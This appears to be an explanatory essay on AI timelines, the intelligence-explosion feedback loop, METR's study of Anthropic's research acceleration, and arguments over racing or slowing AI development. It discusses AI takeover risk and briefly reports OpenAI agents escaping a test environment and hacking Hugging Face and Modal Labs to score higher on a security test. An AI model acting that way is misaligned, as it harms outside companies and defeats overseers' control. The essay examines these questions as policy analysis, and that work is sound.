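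Erdil doesn't deny that AI will help with AI research, but he doubts that the feedback would last. In his account, an explosion, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months, requires AI to become many factors of ten more efficient at using the same computing power before the gains run out. He thinks the evidence for this is too thin to justify high confidence.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

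The scenario *AI 2027* turned this feedback into a sequence of events. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the reasoning behind it:

1. AI becomes good enough at programming and AI research to automate its own development.
2. Within a few months it produces artificial training data and practice environments for its successors, and finds a way for them to learn as efficiently as people do.
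3. The successors master new fields with only a little data from people or from use in the real world.
4. Within a year of the first step, AI is superhuman and can transform the world.

Programming comes first because a computer can check much of the work and the company already employs experts who can correct the rest. The second step is harder to believe. Sutskever thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn as efficiently as a person, and he expects that to take five to 20 years of research. Kokotajlo accepts that today's AI learns inefficiently, but he expects this to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. The two can agree about what is missing and still give very different dates because Kokotajlo expects a much larger and faster workforce to look for it.

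The third step may require data that AI can't generate. An AI company can generate millions of mathematics problems and keep those with verified answers, but it can't generate reliable examples of how patients respond to an untested drug. This will hardly matter if the new learning method needs very little real data. If it needs a lot, AI could automate AI research and still have to wait for laboratories and hospitals to collect the data.

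The scenario team has moved its dates both later and earlier. At the end of December 2025 its updated model put superintelligence at 2034, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay to the "doom timeline". Kokotajlo said at the time that his own forecast was "around 2030". In November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to happen "in 2027 after all", so older articles that give his date as 2034 are out of date.

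He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, as thezvi reports. They expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, so those at the upper end of that range must expect the remaining steps to take only months.

### A simple model of the loop

Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software quality here means how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips. If *r* is 1, doubling cumulative research doubles quality. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find more quickly, so the same doubling of research less than doubles quality.

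Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort per month is proportional to quality. Each successive doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but the researchers supply that effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

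Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. With *r* = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. When *r* is below 1, progress slows even though the researchers keep improving, and at *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before.

This version leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that used to serve a thousand people would spend much of their time waiting for results. One simple way to include this limit is to let effort depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling labour alone multiplies effort by the square root of two, or about 1.4. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 that is 1.26, so the loop slows down where it would have accelerated without the limit. It would accelerate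 only if *r* exceeded 2.

The table gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, assuming quality used to double every six months. At that steady pace, ten doublings take five years. In the last column, handing research over to AI also multiplies research labour by ten at the start.

| Case | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, without a jump in labour | Ten doublings, after a tenfold jump |
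|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years | 4 months |
| *r* = 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| *r* = 1.2, scarce computing power | 1.26 times as long | 17 years | 5.5 years |

The jump in labour matters at least as much as *r*. If *r* is 1.2 and there is no jump, the explosion is slow, with a thousandfold gain taking three years. If *r* is 0.7, the acceleration must eventually fade, but before that, a tenfold jump still produces five years of AI progress in less than three. So someone who denies that the loop would run away can still expect a dangerous burst of progress. If computing power is scarce, however, even a tenfold jump doesn't speed up progress.

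Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. A company with AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Davidson considers a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year possible. Other research, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggests the pace of progress would likely increase twofold to twentyfold.

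*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an August 2026 paper from Forethought, shows that truly runaway growth is impossible unless the time each trip round the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, a limit that the model ignores. If each generation of AI needs a new training run that takes two months, the doublings can't keep getting shorter for ever, however clever the researchers are. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a long time. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so the gap between models is already only a month or two.

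### What anyone knows about *r*

Nobody has measured *r* well, and rough estimates fall on both sides of 1. One method is to divide the past growth of software efficiency by the past growth of research effort, but the result depends on whether effort is measured by the number of researchers or by their computing power. Aschenbrenner's figure for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, half an order of magnitude a year, is about 1.7 doublings a year. If research effort doubled every year over the same period, *r* was about 1.7. If effort grew fourfold a year, as the computing power for the largest training runs did, *r* was about 0.8.

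Counting both equally gives an *r* of about 1.1. That would be enough for acceleration if only labour mattered, but it is well below the 2 needed in the version with scarce computing power. On these rough figures, Erdil's doubts about a fixed pool of chips look well founded.

The best reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind, so the supply of experiments grows as software improves. In that case the simple model, in which *r* only has to exceed 1, is closer to the truth. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, and the largest experiments still need a lot of computing power because the largest models keep growing. How much limited computing power for experiments slows the loop depends on how often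 researchers can learn what they need from small tests.

Economists who have looked at AI research are doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure were the same as *r*, *r* would be between 0.1 and 0.2, far below what Aschenbrenner's figures suggest. The wide gap between these estimates suggests that the strength of the feedback is still poorly understood.

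Even if *r* is high today, it might not stay high, as Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten pointed out in the September discussion with Patel. If the best program that could possibly run on a chip is only somewhat better than today's, even millions of AI researchers will soon run out of improvements to find. Nobody knows how much better that program would be.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

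Patel bases his 2030 forecast on a comparison with mathematics, where AI went in about three years from failing at simple addition to claiming a Millennium Prize Problem. He thinks AI research is similar because a computer can check much of the progress. He expects AI that is very good at this one kind of work to produce as much improvement in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected on X that someone must first define the measure to improve, and that turning vague goals into measures AI can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied in November that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which researchers use to guide pre-training. Besides the video-game test, he listed how many open mathematics problems a model solves and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700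 can work out general relativity. He added that improvements made for one AI task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

Wu also asked where the training data would come from, and Patel's answer is stronger here. He and Jerry Han found in their study that training data has improved in recent years mainly through better filtering and artificial examples. AI researchers did that work without being experts in law or medicine, so AI that can do AI research should be able to do it too.

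His list of measures is less convincing. How well a model predicts unseen text is a good guide to the first stage of training, but it doesn't show whether the model will notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing. AI may not be able to devise the missing tests, given how badly it did when METR asked it to design some. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal on whatever researchers can measure and much less on the abilities that critics say are missing.

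### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important evidence so far comes from a single company. Anthropic let four METR researchers, including Tom Cunningham, study its internal data for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. In a report published on 5 November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

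They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. The acceleration alone would not have shown that AI was responsible, because progress also sped up in 2024, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause this time, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

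Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He agreed with many of the conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics also question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs.

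METR said the estimate may be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But if AI takes over more of the research, the estimate could soon be too low. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

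The public evidence looks different because it leaves out the newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain. Naam wrote in September that he saw no acceleration yet, which was a reasonable reading of the public data at the time.

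Anthropic's own estimates rose quickly over the same months. One of its safety thresholds is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In an August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in its later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR, which also saw the private version of the August report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because of a small and badly framed staff survey.

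METR's estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not one of the four, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

### Why faster workers don't mean equally fast progress

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR measured. Those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers, mostly from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only about 1.7 times as fast. That would happen if AI made 45 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. Making that 45 percent instantaneous would raise the overall figure only to 1.8.

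A July note by METR (2026) applied similar reasoning to an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, while the extra code contributed little because other parts of the research had become the bottleneck. Or AI might have sped up coding much less, while each extra piece of code contributed a lot. Both explanations fit the same rise in code, so the rise alone isn't enough to work out how much faster the research went. John Schulman made the same point from experience, telling Patel that a model which writes far more code than a person doesn't make him 100 times more productive.

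Anthropic's best-known measure has a similar limit. In September 2026 the company said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic counted work as led by Claude if Claude ran it while people supervised, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Todd projected from this trend that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the trend is weak evidence about the last tasks to be automated, which are likely to be the hardest. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the rest had to wait for it, research could never go more than ten times as fast as before.

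OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If that was still true in October, when the agents succeeded at 35 percent of such tasks, they completed fewer than one in five without help.

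One test by outsiders came closer to judging whole pieces of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, both models are now old, and people may judge a machine's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents could do the coding but not produce good enough research, which fits METR's picture of AI as an assistant.

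More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published a paper in September. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, it includes tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that take months. That is later than Kokotajlo's date and far earlier than Erdil's median estimate for full automation.

### How much the November report should change a forecast

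METR's report led others besides Lifland to change their forecasts. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to an acceleration like the one that occurred, and his group calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The sudden agreement among people worried about AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it comes from one report whose key data nobody outside Anthropic and METR can see. These people also form a small circle, and two of its members, Cotra and Christiano, are married.

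The report is good evidence about when AI begins to speed up research, and it counts against the view that the effect would stay small for years. It is much weaker evidence about *r*, because a company that hands a growing share of its work to AI would speed up for a while whether *r* were 0.7 or 1.2. One year of faster progress can't show whether later doublings will take less time or more. Erdil can therefore accept METR's figure and keep most of his doubts about a software intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's view depends on the acceleration continuing after AI has taken over the easier tasks, with a supply of chips that AI software can't increase.

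## Why a short timeline is taken to mean a race between states

A software intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a large one. If AI could do most AI research, a country whose companies got there six months before anyone else might be years ahead by the time its rivals did the same. Many people who expect AGI soon therefore conclude that the United States must build it before China does. Their argument has five premises:

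1. AGI is near.
2. The first state to have it gains a decisive lead, an advantage in AI large enough to dominate rivals and stop them catching up.
3. A rival state is trying to get there first.
4. Moving fast and denying the rival computer chips can secure the lead.
5. The winner can control what it builds.

A short timeline doesn't by itself imply that the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive lead. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 but thinks the feedback from automated research will soon fade has little reason to expect such a lead. A distant date doesn't rule out a race either, because states could start racing well before AGI is close, as the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They count a state as racing if its main aim in advanced AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. A country that spends heavily on AI for its hospitals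 is competing, but it isn't racing in this sense.

### The case for arriving first

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*. He expects the owner of superintelligence to have billions of automated scientists, which could advance military technology by decades in a few years. He illustrates the advantage this would give with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

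Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. He expects the leading country to be able to destroy even a rival's nuclear forces, by tracking its submarines, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any missiles that remain. He admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he fears that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would never again have to worry about a coup or a revolt.

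The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an official version of the argument in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies and a "DX rating" from the defence secretary that would give the project national priority for supplies. It defined AGI as AI that at least equals people in every kind of thinking and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes superintelligence, so the Commission was already assuming part of what makes a lead decisive. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

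Sam Altman's version is more modest because it doesn't depend on a decisive lead. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he set "democratic AI" against "authoritarian AI" in a *Washington Post* article of July 2024. OODA Loop (2024) quotes his warning that authoritarian governments with a lead would force foreign companies to hand over user data and would develop new ways to spy and new cyberweapons. A government could do all of this with an ordinary lead. Altman's remedy was a "U.S.-led global coalition", according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

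Dario Amodei comes closer to Aschenbrenner in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to January 2026. He compares a conflict between a state with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He fears that such a conflict could lead to a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship, and thinks preventing one should be among the highest priorities. China worries him most because it is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He would arm democracies with AI, but within limits, since a government that needs very few people to operate its weapons could use those weapons against its own citizens.

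The physicist Max Tegmark says that Amodei and RAND call this strategy the "entente". He thinks it is fundamentally flawed and bad for American security, whatever one's ethical views. Altman and Amodei also have a commercial interest in the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has cited the race with China when opposing rules on the use of copyrighted material.

### How large a lead would have to be

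People who want to race often seem to imagine that AI will reach some level at which it beats every weaker system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that the size of the gap between two systems matters. If AI progress consists of many small steps, AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

The gap depends on both how many months ahead the leader is and how fast it is moving. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate. With a tenfold speed-up, it equals five years. A six-month lead would match the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War only if progress were 40 to 60 times faster and the speed-up extended from AI software to weapons.

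The Gulf War is also a convenient example for Aschenbrenner because the coalition had already built its weapons, whereas a state with a new superintelligence would at first have mostly designs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. Aschenbrenner can reply that superhuman hackers might shut down an army without any new factories, and that robots would soon build the factories.

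Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between an advantage that lets a state coerce others while nuclear deterrence still works and a "strategic monopoly" that removes the deterrent as well. Only the monopoly would leave a nuclear power at the leading state's mercy. It would require finding and disabling nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, which nobody can rehearse against a real opponent.

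A lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to be decisive without a fast intelligence explosion. Since Erdil thinks an explosion is much less likely than Kokotajlo does, the two should also disagree about how much a state would gain by being first. A lead of several years might be decisive without an explosion, but the leader would have to keep its rivals from copying it for that long.

### Theft, imitation and chips

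At present a rival could probably steal the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, where a company at the highest level can withstand a foreign state's best-resourced operations. They put the AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and doubted that any quick fix could raise them to level four or five.

Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could infiltrate American laboratories almost trivially, and that someone could explain the key algorithmic ideas in an hour-long phone call. Stolen weights would be worse because the thief would have the finished model, and a less cautious thief might then get through the intelligence explosion first. He wants the laboratories locked down quickly, which is harder if AGI is only a year or two away.

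Imitation can also be legal, or nearly so. A company can buy the same access to a better model as any other customer and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a state that did no AI research of its own could still match the best of these open models. If those models are only a few months behind the leading systems, no rival has to be further behind than that, at least until the leaders keep their best models secret or pull away.

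A rival that has copied a model still needs chips to run it and to train the next one. People can copy algorithms and data, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and rogue states. A seller would need a licence naming the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said they were, and a chip could estimate its own location from the delay in signals to known landmarks.

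Amodei also wants to keep chips from China. In an essay on export controls that 404 Media quotes, he argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn that lead into a lasting one.

Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which gives a rough idea of what chip controls could achieve. A rival with all the leader's algorithms but a tenth of its chips would be about one year behind. If it stole the weights too, it would catch up immediately but could run only a tenth as many copies of the model. That would be a serious handicap if progress depended on how many AI researchers each side could run.

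Aschenbrenner doubts that export controls would hold China back for long. In 2024 he argued that the less advanced chips China could already make would be good enough. By his figures, manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20 percent of the price of an Nvidia AI chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. If each chip cost China three times as much to make and the seller's profit stayed the same, the whole data centre would cost less than a quarter more. But he left open how many chips China could make. He also noted that weaker chips need more electricity for the same work, though China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

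Cheaper training methods could weaken the controls too. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the Biden administration, in its last days, issued a rule to govern access to AI computing power worldwide, around the same time that the Chinese company DeepSeek was releasing competitive, low-cost open models. A government may also relax its own rules. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

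Chip controls are more useful if AGI arrives soon. If it arrives in 2027, a control that delays China's chip supply by three years could last through the decisive period. If it arrives in 2045, China has nearly two decades to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to do so. But a short timeline also leaves the companies less time to prevent theft.

### Sabotage by the side that is losing

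A rival that can't catch up may try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, think the major powers can already do this to one another. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state knows that if it tries to build superintelligence, a rival can disable the project, so none of them succeeds.

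The rival would start with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data to make the model disappointing. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. The leader could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. The delay of several years would use up even the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for.

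They therefore regard the Commission's Manhattan Project as dangerous. Satellites could easily spot the site, many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and China would act before the United States won. The more decisive a lead would be, the more a rival should risk to prevent it, so convincing other governments that the first state to reach AGI will rule the world makes that lead harder to secure. Aschenbrenner also expects a strong incentive to attack the other side's computers before that side gets too far ahead. Once an American victory was clear, he would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence. But a government that expected to lose might attack before it received the offer.

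Deterrence by sabotage has its own weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving while everyone avoided building giant data centres, so smaller or scattered ones might eventually be enough. They also note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even between countries at war. If AI companies became good at defending their networks, countries would have to threaten missile strikes instead, and a false report about what a data centre was training could start a war.

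A state also has to know when to act. Unlike a missile launch, progress towards superintelligence may be gradual, and a data centre looks much the same whether it is running a customer service bot or training the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules. They also propose that states agree in advance which attack would answer which provocation, and that they put data centres far from cities. These measures would help, but agreeing on all of them would already take a good deal of cooperation.

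### Whether the winner controls what it builds

A state that loses control of its superintelligence gains nothing from winning the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control would be likely if people ran fully automated AI research at full speed with the best safeguards available in 2025. They say a government that fears defeat might accept a chance of losing control greater than one in ten. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million.

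Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously and uses it as an argument for a large lead. He argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its AI safer, while a two-month lead would leave it no margin. This is reasonable, but the leader must be willing to give up part of its lead when every month seems most valuable. It must also know how large its lead is, although its rival has strong reasons to hide its progress.

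Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another reply from supporters of racing. Researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying it, and capable models may do some of that research themselves, so slowing down would slow safety work too. The two philosophers answer that racing leaves less time for this work at every stage. If it doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also of little use if the state developing it won't stop when it finds them.

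They add that making AI obey its owners would prevent only one of five kinds of catastrophe, an AI takeover against its owners' wishes. The owners might misuse it, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop them. Rapid change might break down one institution after another, and people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. If each of the five had, for illustration, an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent, and eliminating the first would reduce that only to about 19 percent. They acknowledge, though, that ruling out a takeover could make misuse more likely, because obedient AI is also a better tool for a dictator. The risks may therefore not be independent.

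### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of an AI race in which rivals trade safety for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it, among other works, to support their assumption that a state in a race will give up some safety to get ahead.

They then present the choice as a simple game. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both hold back than that both race. The authors lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the lead may not be decisive. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

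This is true only in a strict sense. In the revised game, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. The case against racing has to rest on the paper's other claims, especially the claim that a state can influence what its rival does.

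A game with invented numbers illustrates how much the incentive to race depends on the value of winning. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The chance of disaster is 30 percent if both race, 15 percent if one does and 5 percent if neither does, and a disaster gives each state a payoff of −100. If there is no disaster, each state gets 40 when both hold back. A state that races alone always wins, and two racing states are equally likely to win. If winning is worth 100 and losing −50, each state's expected payoff when both race is 0.7 × (100 − 50)/2 − 0.3 × 100 = −12.5.

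| What the two states do | Winning 100, losing −50 | Winning 50, losing 30 | Winning 50, losing −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | −12.5 each | −2 each | −30 each |
| Only one races | 70 for the racer, −57.5 for the other | 27.5 for the racer, 10.5 for the other | 27.5 for the racer, −57.5 for the other |
| Neither races | 33 each | 33 each | 33 each |

In the first column, AGI gives a decisive lead. Each state races whatever the other does, because 70 is better than 33 and −12.5 is better than −57.5, and both end up far worse off than if both had held back. In the second column, AGI is valuable, but the loser can still buy or copy it. Each state holds back whatever the other does, because 33 is better than 27.5 and 10.5 is better than −2. The two columns have the same risks and differ only in the size of the prize.

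Raising the risk of disaster has less effect on a state's choice than raising the harm a disaster would do. In the first column, with everything else unchanged, a state would prefer to let its rival race alone only if the chance of disaster in a two-sided race exceeded 66 percent. But if the harm from a disaster were set at 470 or more instead of 100, making it over nine times the harm from losing, neither state would gain by racing. Two governments that agree on every probability can therefore make opposite choices if one thinks human extinction would be about twice as bad as foreign domination and the other thinks it would be ten times as bad.

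### A rival that may not be racing

In the table's last column, losing is terrible but winning brings only a modest gain. Each state wants to do whatever the other does, so its choice depends on what it believes about its rival.

The early arguments for racing offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The Commission's key findings describe Chinese work on advanced AI models and military uses of AI, but they don't mention a Chinese programme to build AGI. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognised the importance of AGI, and argued that the United States should plan for a full Chinese effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied in 2025 that a race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving many leading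 models away. If no race was under way then, a public American programme to win one could have persuaded China to start.

Aschenbrenner answers that a state can't safely rely on its rival's restraint. The arms treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that broke an AI treaty could gain that lead before anyone caught it. The last column gives him some support, even though it assumes a modest prize. With those payoffs, a state should hold back only if it is more than 83 percent sure that its rival will too.

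## Why a short timeline is also taken to mean slowing down

Many people who want to slow AI down expect AGI just as soon as those who want to race for it do. Most of them also accept that superintelligence would give overwhelming power to whoever controlled it. But they reject the last premise of the race argument, that the winner could control what it builds. If nobody can control the system, it matters little which country built it.

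Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel in November 2026 that unless someone slows the AI companies substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended). Paul Christiano told Patel the same month that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that advanced AI will cause extinction or derail civilisation at roughly one in three, though he calls the figure intuitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). A government could put the chance much lower and still prefer to slow down if it thought losing control would be far worse than losing to a rival.

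Slowing progress also delays AGI by less if the timeline is short. If AGI is one year away, halving the pace of progress delays it by a year. If it is due in 2040, halving the pace delays it by about fourteen years. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1 percent of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A delay that did nothing for safety would only lead to more deaths, so the value of a delay depends largely on how people would use the time.

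### What each proposal asks

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

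The letter's signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, because "today the world lacks" them, as quoted in ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The request is modest, which helps explain why so many people with different views could sign the letter.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had asked for much more earlier that month. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, and describes it as the least bad plan it knows of. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast for the start of an intelligence explosion to 2027, so keeping the 2040 date might now require a delay of up to thirteen years.

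Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve their models more slowly without stopping. Two developments changed his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
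2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with other countries.

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment. For someone who expects those levels in one or two years, halving the pace would add roughly that much time. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds principles for legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, one of them is a speed limit on full self-improvement.

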